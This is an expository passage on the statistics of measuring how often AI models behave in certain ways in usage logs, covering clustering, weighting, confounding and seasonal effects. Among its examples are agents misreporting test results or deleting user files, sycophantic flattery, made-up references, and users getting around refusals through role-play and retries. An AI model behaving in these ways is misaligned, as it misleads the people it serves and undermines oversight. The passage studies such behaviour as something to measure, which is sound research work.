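Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had to sample individual tool calls from agents that customers build on its API, because the company cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Of the 998,481 calls sampled, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample over-represents agents that make many calls in a row.

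A rate of 0.8% of calls being irreversible could correspond to very different rates per session. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 10% of sessions with 13 calls and 59% of sessions with 111 calls would contain at least one irreversible action. But some agents exist to send emails while others only read files, so irreversible actions are probably concentrated in fewer sessions than these figures suggest.

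Turns also vary in how much work they involve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task leads to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. In Claude Code, new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experience with the product is different from knowledge of a task, but if experienced users' turns also contain more actions, they might interrupt no more often per action than new users do.

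The best unit to count depends on what the rate is for. The tool call suits a study of a safeguard that approves or blocks each action. The session is more useful for a behaviour such as deleting the user's files, since one occurrence can ruin the whole task. The turn suits a study of whether the agent followed an instruction. The count should include only cases where the behaviour was possible. An agent cannot misreport test results in a session without tests, and including such sessions would make the rate depend on how often people ask for tests.

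### Many conversations from one user

The usual standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), assumes that the n units are independent, but conversations from the same user often are not. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of the cues the classifiers looked for, most users triggered the classifier rarely or never, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Once researchers have seen several conversations from one of those few users, another conversation from the same user adds little information about users in general.

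The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one user's conversations are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between users, ranging from 0 if the behaviour is equally common for every user to 1 if it appears in either all or none of each user's conversations.

Suppose each user contributes m conversations, and the result of each has variance σ². If the conversations were independent, the sum of one user's results would have variance mσ². Correlation adds a covariance of ICC × σ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by

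design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 100,000 conversations from 5,000 users, twenty each, and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The sample is equivalent to about 34,500 independent conversations, and the standard error is 1.7 times what it would be if all 100,000 were independent. Collecting more conversations from the same users helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of users divided by the ICC, which is 50,000 here.

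*Who Gets Named* (2026) measured clustering by prompt rather than by user. It collected 2,400 replies from language models, an average of twenty per prompt. The ICC was 0.258 and the design effect 5.9, so the sample was equivalent to about 407 independent replies.

Rare behaviours can have a high ICC if they are confined to a few users. If 98% of users never encounter a behaviour and 2% encounter it in half of their conversations, the overall rate is only 1%, but the ICC is 0.49. With twenty conversations per user, the design effect is about 10, and 100,000 conversations are equivalent to fewer than 10,000 independent ones.

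Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends using the average number of texts per person for m when people contribute different numbers of texts. This works if the numbers differ moderately, but chatbot use is often very uneven. Suppose 900 users have one conversation each and 100 users have 41 each. The average is 5, which gives a design effect of 1.4 at an ICC of 0.1. But the variance depends on the sum of the squared conversation counts divided by the total number of conversations. This is 33.8, so the design effect is 4.3.

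Researchers do not need to estimate the ICC to get a correct standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which for large samples amounts to the following steps:

1. Score each conversation 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and subtract the overall rate.
2. Add up the differences for each user.
3. Square each user's total and add up the squares.
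4. Take the square root and divide by the number of conversations.

For example, if 100 users have ten conversations each, and the behaviour occurs in all ten conversations of five users and nowhere else, the rate is 5%. The deviations from that rate add up to 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 for each of the five users and −0.5 for each of the other 95. The squares of these totals add up to 475, so the standard error is √475 / 1,000, or 2.2 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats the thousand conversations as independent, gives 0.7 points. Miller found a similar gap on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was about three times the usual one.

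Another method is the cluster bootstrap, in which researchers draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each drawn user's conversations, and recalculate the rate. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. The method works less well with few users. In Anglin's simulations with twenty people and about thirty texts each, 95% intervals from a version of this method contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling the texts within each person as well raised this to 94.7%.

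All these methods require identifying which conversations come from the same person. WildChat's hashed internet addresses are far less reliable for this than Copilot's logins and cookies, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out. Treating several people at one address as a single user usually does little harm to the standard error. Treating one person with several addresses as several users is worse, because the calculation then assumes that related conversations are independent, and the standard error is too small.

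Published studies differ in how they handle multiple conversations from the same user. Anthropic's study of expertise analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. It clusters the standard errors in its regressions by user and bases some of its confidence intervals on distinct accounts. Sharma and colleagues report that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That is about the width expected from 1.5 million independent conversations, so the interval does not appear to allow for clustering. With a design effect of 2, it would be 1.4 times as wide.

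Replies within a conversation are also related. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested whether various measurements of a reply were associated with labels for manipulation, using 11,639 pairs of messages and replies from 202 conversations. Treating every pair as independent gave 65 statistically significant associations, but 30 of them were no longer significant after he allowed for the dependence, partly by resampling whole conversations. This share may be unusually high, since the data came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the pairs. In three public collections of human dialogue, at most 5.3% of the findings lost significance. Clustering by user accounts for both kinds of dependence, because all of a user's replies are in the same cluster, but four users are too few for it.

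### What a sample without cases can show

Even a large random sample contains few cases of a rare behaviour. If conversations are independent, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases. Estimating a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs in 0.05% of conversations, researchers need to grade about 200,000 conversations to find that many.

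A sample may also contain no cases. If the true rate is r, the probability of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of three, an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. After 3,000 conversations without a case, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. She also shows that a clean result may barely distinguish between lower rates. Zero failures in 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%.

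The rule assumes that observations are independent. If 100,000 conversations from 5,000 users contain no cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.003% of conversations. But if the behaviour is confined to certain users, the sample is closer to 5,000 observations than to 100,000, and the upper limit is then about 0.06% of users.

### Oversampling likely cases

Researchers can find more cases for the same effort by running a small classifier over all the traffic and sending the conversations it flags to a more careful grader. Sharma and colleagues did this with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. The researchers found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations.

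The screen misses some cases. In a validation test, it kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the patterns studied. If it also misses a tenth of the severe cases, the true rate is about 0.084%. That correction assumes that the screen works as well on ordinary traffic as it did in the validation test. Grading a random sample of the rejected conversations would be a more direct check.

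*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect grievances in text, explains what different samples can show. A random sample of all sentences gives the overall rate of grievances. A sample of the sentences that a dictionary flags shows how often the dictionary is right, and a sample of sentences with low dictionary scores shows what it misses. Neither of the last two gives the overall rate by itself, but researchers can estimate it by combining samples from flagged and unflagged text if they weight them correctly.

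The standard method for this is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let π_i be the probability that conversation i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With N conversations in the population, the estimated rate is

R̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i,

where the sum covers the sampled conversations. Each sampled case therefore has a weight of 1/π_i. The estimate is unbiased because a conversation enters with probability π_i and then counts 1/π_i times, so on average it counts exactly once. This requires every conversation to have some chance of selection. If researchers never grade any unflagged conversations, those have a π_i of zero, and no weight can make up for their absence.

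Suppose a log contains 10 million conversations and a cheap classifier flags 2% of them. Researchers draw 10,000 conversations at random from each group, and a careful grader finds 200 cases among the flagged ones and a single case among the others:

| | Conversations in log | Sampled | Weight | Cases found | Estimated cases in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
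| Unflagged | 9,800,000 | 10,000 | 980 | 1 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | | 201 | 4,980 |

The estimated rate is 4,980 / 10,000,000, or about 0.05%. Dividing the 201 cases by the 20,000 graded conversations would give 1%, which is twenty times too high.

The single unflagged case provides a fifth of the estimate. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is 0.003 percentage points for the flagged part and 0.010 for the unflagged part, so the unflagged part accounts for over 90% of the variance. The estimate would have been 0.040% with no unflagged case and 0.060% with two.

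The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 0.03% to 0.07%, but it is unreliable when it depends on one case. An exact calculation gives a range of 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number of cases compatible with observing one. If the flagged part equals its estimate, that range puts the overall rate between 0.04% and about 0.095%. The classifier catches an estimated 80% of all cases, but the share could be as low as 42%.

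A simple random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain only about ten cases, and its standard error would be 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.010 for the stratified sample. The stratified sample finds twenty times as many cases but reduces the standard error by only about a third, because nearly all the extra cases come from the flagged group, where the rate was already fairly certain. For a total of 20,000 conversations, the standard error is smallest when each group is sampled in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it, which means about 4,400 flagged and 15,600 unflagged conversations.

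A better classifier helps more, because it leaves fewer cases in the unflagged group. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) used a classifier to estimate the number of hate crimes in a large set of texts. Two stratified methods had estimated design effects of 0.038 and 0.11, so their variances were about 1/26 and 1/9 of a simple random sample's. The paper also includes a warning about using stratified random sampling when the category is very rare.

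If the unflagged sample contains no cases, the standard formula gives that group a variance of zero, and the estimate looks far more precise than it is. In the example, by the rule of three, the rate among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.03%, which could add almost 0.03 percentage points to an estimate of 0.04%.

The weights must also reflect how researchers drew the sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long conversation histories, used a quick heuristic to sort user messages by how much memory they seemed to require. Later checks disagreed with the heuristic in 44.6% of comparable cases, but the dataset keeps the original labels so that others can see how the sample was drawn. If a study uses such labels to set selection probabilities, replacing them with corrected ones would give the wrong weights. A flagged conversation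 in the example keeps its weight of 20 even if the grader finds that it was harmless.

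## How users sort themselves by plan, activity and staying

Users of an AI product decide whether to pay, how often to come back and when to leave. These decisions are related to what they ask, and often to how the model has responded. A comparison between groups of users therefore mixes differences in the model's behaviour with differences between the users.

### What a plan changes

A user's plan, or tier, affects which model answers and how. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, users on paid plans could choose a model themselves, but only Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts could use GPT-5.5 Pro. Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller "mini" model. Free users' limit could vary with the market, system load and their own use. OpenAI also advertises the Go plan as having a larger context window, the amount of text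 a model can take in at once.

The rules also change often. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that by August 2026 free users could send unlimited text messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists separate limits for tools such as file uploads, image creation and data analysis.

Two users on the same plan may also get different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, describes a router that sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on the question's complexity. If the reasoning model makes more mistakes in the log than the fast one, that may only be because it gets harder questions.

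The plan also reflects who the user is. Someone who writes software for a living probably has more reason to pay than someone who wants to talk after a breakup. So the type of user affects both which model answers and what the conversation is about. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can make two identical models appear to behave differently.

### Comparing plans on the same mix of topics

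Suppose free users talk to one model and paying users to another, and both models flatter the user in 1% of ordinary conversations and 4% of emotional ones. Emotional conversations make up 40% of free traffic and 10% of paid traffic.

| | Emotional share | Rate in ordinary chats | Rate in emotional chats | Raw rate | Rate if 25% were emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 40% | 1% | 4% | 2.2% | 1.75% |
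| Paid | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.3% | 1.75% |

The raw rate for free users is 1.7 times the rate for paying users, although the two models behave identically on each topic. The last column removes the difference by direct standardisation, a method that epidemiologists use to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. Researchers choose one standard mix of topics, with a share s_k for each stratum k, and apply it to both models:

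standardised rate = Σ s_k r_k.

This is the same weighted average as the overall rate R, but with one set of weights for both models.

When the models themselves differ, the result can depend on which mix of topics is used as the standard. Suppose the free model flatters in 1.5% of ordinary conversations and 3% of emotional ones, while the paid model keeps its rates of 1% and 4%. On the paid mix, the free model flatters more (1.65% against 1.3%). On the free mix, it flatters slightly less (2.1% against 2.2%). The order reverses once more than a third of conversations are emotional. Researchers who want to know what would happen if free users got the paid model should use the free mix. They should also publish the rate for each stratum, so that others can apply a different mix.

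Standardising reduces precision when a stratum with few conversations in the data gets a large weight. For independent conversations, the squared standard error is Σ s_k² r_k(1 − r_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of conversations in stratum k. With 10,000 paid conversations from the table, of which 1,000 are emotional, the raw rate has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Standardising to the free mix raises it to 0.26 points, because the 1,000 emotional conversations now get 40% of the weight.

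The method corrects only for differences that the strata capture. Free and paying users may bring different emotional problems, such as a crisis at home and a row with a manager, and the model may respond differently to each problem. Finer strata help, but each contains fewer conversations, and some may be empty.

### When some users never meet a model

Standardisation needs a rate for every stratum in the standard mix. If a model serves only a coding product, its log may contain no emotional conversations, so its rate in them could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the standard mix is 25% emotional and the model's rate in ordinary conversations is 1%, its standardised rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to 25.75%. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

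More data will help if a stratum is empty by chance, but not if the product's rules keep it empty. The rules for GPT-5.5 barred free users from GPT-5.5 Pro, so even a complete log would contain no examples of how that model behaves with them. Researchers could standardise by topic and ignore the plan, but they would be assuming that free and paying users' conversations on the same topic are alike in every way that affects the model's behaviour.

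Researchers can partly test this assumption with GPT-5.5, which was available on every plan. If it behaved differently with free and paying users on the same topics, the strata must be missing something, such as the kind of problem or the plan's memory and tools. If it behaved the same way, the assumption would be more believable for GPT-5.5 Pro, though still unproven. The safest option is to limit the comparison to users who could have encountered both models.

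### Tests and rule changes that help separate plan from user

The *GPT-5 System Card* reports changes in sycophancy separately for free and paying users. In early A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These results come from a random sample of replies, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

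If OpenAI assigned the models at random, as is usual in A/B tests, each figure is a fair comparison of two models within one plan, and the figures are good evidence that the new model was less sycophantic in both groups. The difference between 69% and 75% could reflect the users, the topics they raise or the features of the plan. It could also be chance, since the card gives no margin of error. The card omits the rates themselves, so the figures do not show which group met more sycophancy. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 4% of replies to free users and 2% of replies to paying users, the new rates would be 1.24% and 0.5%, but other starting rates could have fallen by the same percentages.

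Without an experiment, researchers can look for a rule that changes the model while the user stays the same, such as a switch to a smaller model at a usage limit. They could compare the last ten replies before a Plus user's 160th message with the first ten after it. Both sets come from the same person within a few hours, and the main difference is the model. But the comparison covers only people who send 160 messages in three hours, and some of them will stop at the limit or save their important questions for later. A sudden drop in messages or a change of topic at the limit would suggest this. The free plan's variable limit is less useful because it depended partly on each person's own use.

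A change in the rules can also serve as a natural experiment, but companies often change several things at once. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* describes an update that removed the limit on free text chats, brought a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT, and gave Plus and Pro users control over its thinking time. Comparing behaviour before and after the update can't separate the effects of these changes.

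A change that affects only one plan is more useful. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, Go users lost the voice model GPT-Live-1 and got the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, while Plus users kept the larger model. Suppose the rate of some behaviour rose from 2.0% to 2.6% among Go users and from 1.5% to 1.7% among Plus users. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 0.4 percentage points as the estimated effect of the smaller model. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to have different starting rates, but it assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount if Go users had kept the larger model.

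The same update complicates the comparison because it also stopped switching Plus users to a smaller voice model when they reached their limit. Researchers could avoid this problem by using only conversations from before users reached the limit. They should also group people by the plan they had before the update, since Go users who disliked the new voice might have upgraded to Plus.

Offering a paid plan for free would help if the company chose recipients without regard to how they use the product, for example by lottery. Not everyone will accept, and those who do are unlikely to be typical, so researchers should compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. If the average rate is 2.0% with the offer and 2.3% without it, and 30% of people accept, the plan lowers the rate by 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 percentage point among those who accept. This assumes the offer affects conduct only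 through the plan. Part of the effect may come from people asking different things once they have more tools. Researchers could check this by replaying recorded conversations through both models.

### Heavy users differ from their first days

If heavy users of a product ask different things from light users, they may have learned to do so, or they may have been different from the start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, separates these explanations by following individual users over six months of 2024.

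Hicke and Tomlinson sampled 11,905 users, stratified by active days, and included all 812,650 of their conversations. They compared users with 1–10, 11–25, and 26 or more active days. They used sentence length as a rough measure of complexity, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled each conversation's topic, its purpose and whether the user's task was completed. A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day showed how overall traffic was changing.

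The most active group had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each and wrote longer sentences. Programming made up 8.9% of their conversations, compared with 5.1% in the least active group, while travel made up 1.2%, compared with 3.2%. They also completed more tasks, with a difference in completion of 19 percentage points for summaries.

Hicke and Tomlinson then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Individuals changed little, with their messages becoming 6–10% more complex and task completion rising by 0–2%. Changes in the traffic as a whole were about three times as large as those in individuals, and differences between activity groups were about ten times as large. People who would become heavy users already differed from other users in their early conversations. If anything, each person's use narrowed, with the number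 of different purposes and topics falling by about 10–30%.

To check that the changes in overall traffic came from new users, Hicke and Tomlinson took people with only one to four active days, who had little time to learn, and grouped them by when they started. Those who joined later differed from those who joined earlier in the same way that later traffic differed from earlier traffic. One measure, messages per conversation, rose by about half in overall traffic but fell over time for individual users who were moderately active.

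The least active group includes recent arrivals as well as people with little interest, since someone who joined in mid-September could not have 26 active days before the data ended on 30 September. This probably makes the reported differences between activity groups too small, because later arrivals tended to behave more like heavy users.

The completion results are less reliable. When the two researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations by hand, they agreed with each other on 62%, while one agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had typed only "Hi" and had no real task. Heavy users may therefore be better at stating a concrete task, not at getting it done. Individual users could also have changed in opposite directions, which the averages would not show.

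A fall in sycophancy over six months could come from new users who ask for more code and less advice. Researchers can check this by following groups of people who joined in the same month. Comparing this month's new and long-standing users does not show how people change as they gain experience, because the long-standing users joined at a different time and are also the ones who stayed.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

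Some kinds of conduct occur mostly with a small group of heavy users. Phang and colleagues looked for emotional cues in conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, where people talk to the model aloud. People joined the heavy-user group on the first day they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages, and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users.

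Each of the study's classifiers detected one cue, such as the user seeking support or the model calling the user by a pet name. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and the one for pet names more than twice as often. Even among heavy users, only the top tenth triggered a typical classifier regularly. A random sample of ChatGPT users would contain very few of these people, so recruiting from heavy users was a sensible way to find them.

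The group does not map simply onto ChatGPT's users as a whole. It included people who had a single day of extraordinary use alongside people who talked for hours every day. Phang and colleagues note that they began observing people only after their use was already heavy, which may have biased the results. One likely effect is regression to the mean, because people selected on an unusually busy day will tend to be less busy afterwards, whatever the model does. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues stayed level or became less common for most and became more common for a minority. Some of the decline could come from how these users were selected.

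The study also shows that comparing users by the feature they choose can mislead. In a sample of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But the accompanying trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. The text model's replies even contained more of these cues than those of either version of the voice model.

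Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That is the best explanation of the two results, but the trial was an imperfect test. Participants had assigned topics in two of its three task conditions, people assigned to voice could also type, and only 981 of 2,539 recruits completed the study. Voice might still affect people who would choose it themselves.

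### How a refusal affects whether people continue

People can also leave because of what the model does. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used 354,127 conversations with 15 models to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that the user writes again in the same conversation. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a public website where visitors could try different models.

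Comparing users who were refused with others would be misleading, because models refuse risky requests more often, and people who send such requests are less likely to continue whatever the answer. Users of Koala-13b, an early chat model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. When Kireyev adjusted for the content of the request, the gap shrank to 3 points and was not distinguishable from zero.

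The adjustment relies on randomness in a model's output. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and accept it in another. One request for a cartoon plot appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. If chance determined which users were refused, a difference between what they and the other users did next is an effect of the refusal.

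The method has four steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose opening message has at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, since most refusals occur there.
2. Have a grader decide whether the first reply is a refusal.
3. Turn each opening message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings.
4. Compare refused and answered conversations with similar embeddings and risk scores.

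Kireyev did the last step in several ways. Matching pairs up near-identical messages, but it discards conversations without a close match. The main estimate keeps them all. It uses two predictions based on the opening message: e, the chance that the model refuses, and m₀, the chance that the user writes again if the model answers. With Y equal to 1 if the user did write again and 0 otherwise, and n refused conversations,

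effect = (1/n) × [Σ_refused (Y − m₀) − Σ_answered (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)].

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects the prediction m₀ using conversations in which the model answered, with more weight on messages it was likely to refuse. In one of the nine refusals of the cartoon request, m₀ was 0.29 and the user left, so that conversation contributes −0.29 to the first sum.

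Kireyev analysed each model separately in each collection of conversations. Thirteen of these model-collection pairs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

The effect of a refusal may also depend partly on the user population. For one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o, the effect was 7.6 points in general WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Kireyev takes this difference as a sign that the population matters, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If the two samples are independent, the 4.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could be due to chance.

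All of these estimates rest on assumptions:

- **Nothing else separates refused from answered users.** This would fail if the model reacted to something in the message that the embedding misses, such as wording meant to get around its safeguards, and if people who write that way are also more persistent. In six of the 13 combinations, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. The others are less secure.
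- **Similar messages receive both responses.** This is the overlap condition again. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky messages, and nearly half of them had a predicted chance of refusal above 90%. With so few comparable answers, its estimate had a margin of about 12 points either way, and Kireyev excluded it from the main results.
- **One conversation does not affect another.** In the three largest WildChat samples, around 80% of matched pairs came from a single internet address, often because someone had sent the same message twice. A user who meets a refusal, opens a new chat and tries again counts as having stopped. The estimates therefore describe people leaving a conversation, and Kireyev does not claim that they leave the product.

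Users who continue after a refusal mostly keep pursuing the same request. In the main results, 58% of their non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tricks such as role-play, compared with 6.5% of messages that followed an answer. In one sample of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which make the model try again. In a spot check, the model often then produced what it had refused.

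### Samples that the model's own conduct selects

People react to what a model does, so the later parts of a log are not a fair sample of the situations in which it is used. Suppose a thousand people send the same request, and the model refuses half of them. If 40% continue after an answer and 25% after a refusal, 200 people continue after an answer and 125 after a refusal. Refusals then make up 50% of all first replies, but only 38% of first replies in the conversations that continued. A study that keeps only longer conversations, as many do, would report the lower figure.

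Retries can change the measured refusal rate even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose half of all requests are sensitive, the model refuses sensitive requests half the time and never refuses others, and everyone retries until it answers. A sensitive request then gets two replies on average, one of them a refusal. The refusal rate is 25% among first replies, 33% among all replies and zero among last replies. Researchers therefore have to state which replies they counted.

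Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are selected in a similar way, because users rate only the replies they feel moved to rate. If 5% of replies are flattering, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of flattering replies and 1% of others, flattering replies make up 9.5% of those with a thumbs-up, almost twice their true share. Relying on such data can also change the model. After withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by Willison).

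Over months, some people leave the product altogether. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally active users use the model for sensitive topics and meet a refusal in 20% of their conversations, while the other 900 meet a refusal in 2% of theirs. The overall refusal rate is 3.8%. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave, the rate falls to 3.0%, even though the model treats every remaining user as before.

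Researchers can correct for this by weighting each remaining user by the inverse of their group's chance of staying. The 50 remaining users in the first group each count twice, the 810 in the second each count 1.11 times, and the rate returns to 3.8%. This works only if, within each group, the users who stayed resemble those who left. If the users who met the most refusals were the most likely to leave, the corrected rate is still too low.

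Standardisation can go wrong for the same reason. If flattery makes conversations longer, comparing two models only on conversations of equal length can hide part of the difference between them. It is safer to build strata from things settled before the model replied, such as the opening message or the month the user joined. The user's plan is usually safe to use within a single conversation, but it may not be over a longer period, because people who like a model's answers are probably more willing to pay for it.

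## Seasons, weekdays and news events

A log can also change because the same users need different things at different times. Students send less homework in December, office workers draft fewer emails on Saturdays, and many Americans ask about tax in mid-April. These shifts change the traffic mix, and often the overall conduct rate, even though the model stays the same.

### The day and the week

For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously so that it could study single days and hours. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On nights and weekends, a larger share of work conversations involved tasks from well-paid occupations, and a smaller share involved tasks such as clerical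 work and telemarketing.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project, which published its first reports in October 2026, found similar rhythms in 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Work questions peaked in mid-morning, at about one conversation in nine. Health questions peaked around 5 and 6 a.m., at about one in eight, compared with one in ten overall. These are shares of each hour's conversations, so people may still ask more health questions at noon than at 5 a.m. Most people are asleep then, and those awake are probably more likely to be ill or worried.

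The Rutgers conversations came from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States, and the published figures cover the 65,689 adults among them. The project's home page doesn't describe how the panel was recruited or mention any weighting, so the levels may not apply to ChatGPT users in general. The timing of the peaks is more reliable, because a panel with too many students would exaggerate the effect of the school calendar without changing the dates of the holidays.

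For *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled about 144,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, 37.5 million in all. The sample excluded enterprise accounts. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. On desktop computers, work and career overtook technology as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. The hourly pattern for Copilot as a whole therefore depends partly on how many people are using it on a computer rather than a phone.

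The study reports topics' ranks instead of their shares of traffic, but researchers need the shares to work out how much a conduct rate would change. A topic could grow from 12% to 20% of traffic and remain in first place, while two topics at 4.0% and 4.1% could swap places after a tiny change.

Published figures about when people use AI can also sound more striking than they are. According to OpenAI, seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours (Fierce Healthcare, *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*). A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, so the figure is not evidence that people save health questions for the evening. A study that sampled only during office hours would still miss most of these conversations.

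### The school year and other fixed dates

In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over winter break and declined again in the summer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that topics related to school, such as science and language learning, became less common in the summer.

An invented example shows what this can do to a conduct rate. Suppose a model makes up a reference in 3% of schoolwork conversations and in 0.5% of all others. During term, schoolwork is 12% of traffic, and over winter break it falls to 6%:

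| | Schoolwork share | From schoolwork | From other conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 12% | 0.36% | 0.44% | 0.80% |
| Winter break | 6% | 0.18% | 0.47% | 0.65% |

The overall rate falls by almost a fifth. If the developer had released a new model in mid-December, it would appear to make up fewer references than the old one, even if the two behaved identically. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the rate really did fall. With 100,000 independent conversations from each period, the difference is about four standard errors. Standardising both periods to the same share of schoolwork removes the difference, provided that schoolwork over the holidays resembles schoolwork during term, which it may not if university applications replace weekly exercises.

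Some dates affect usage for a much shorter time. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Copilot conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day.

Seasonal patterns also differ between countries. Australian schools take their long break in December and January, when European and American schools are closed for only a week or two. In a worldwide sample, these patterns partly cancel out, so overall traffic may look steady while each country's traffic changes a lot. It is safer to estimate the seasonal pattern for each country and then combine the results.

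### News events

A news event can change how people write about a topic without making the topic much more common. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) compared American WildChat conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024. Politics did not become substantially more common, though the estimate depended on how broadly Zu defined political content. In political messages, however, users stated opinions more often, used more heated language and took more extreme positions.

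Conversations from outside the United States showed no comparable shift. This suggests that a chatbot update on the same day was not the cause, since an update would probably have affected users everywhere. The design cannot show whether the same people wrote differently or different people used the chatbot, but either would pose the same problem for measuring a conduct rate.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of political conversations where the user takes an explicit stance and in 2% of the others. About 8% of political conversations in Zu's WildChat data contain such a stance, so the model would flatter users in 4.2% of political conversations. If the share doubled to 16% after an election, the rate would rise to 6.5%. Standardising by topic would not correct for this, because the share of political conversations has not changed. Researchers would also need to stratify political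 conversations by whether the user takes a stance.

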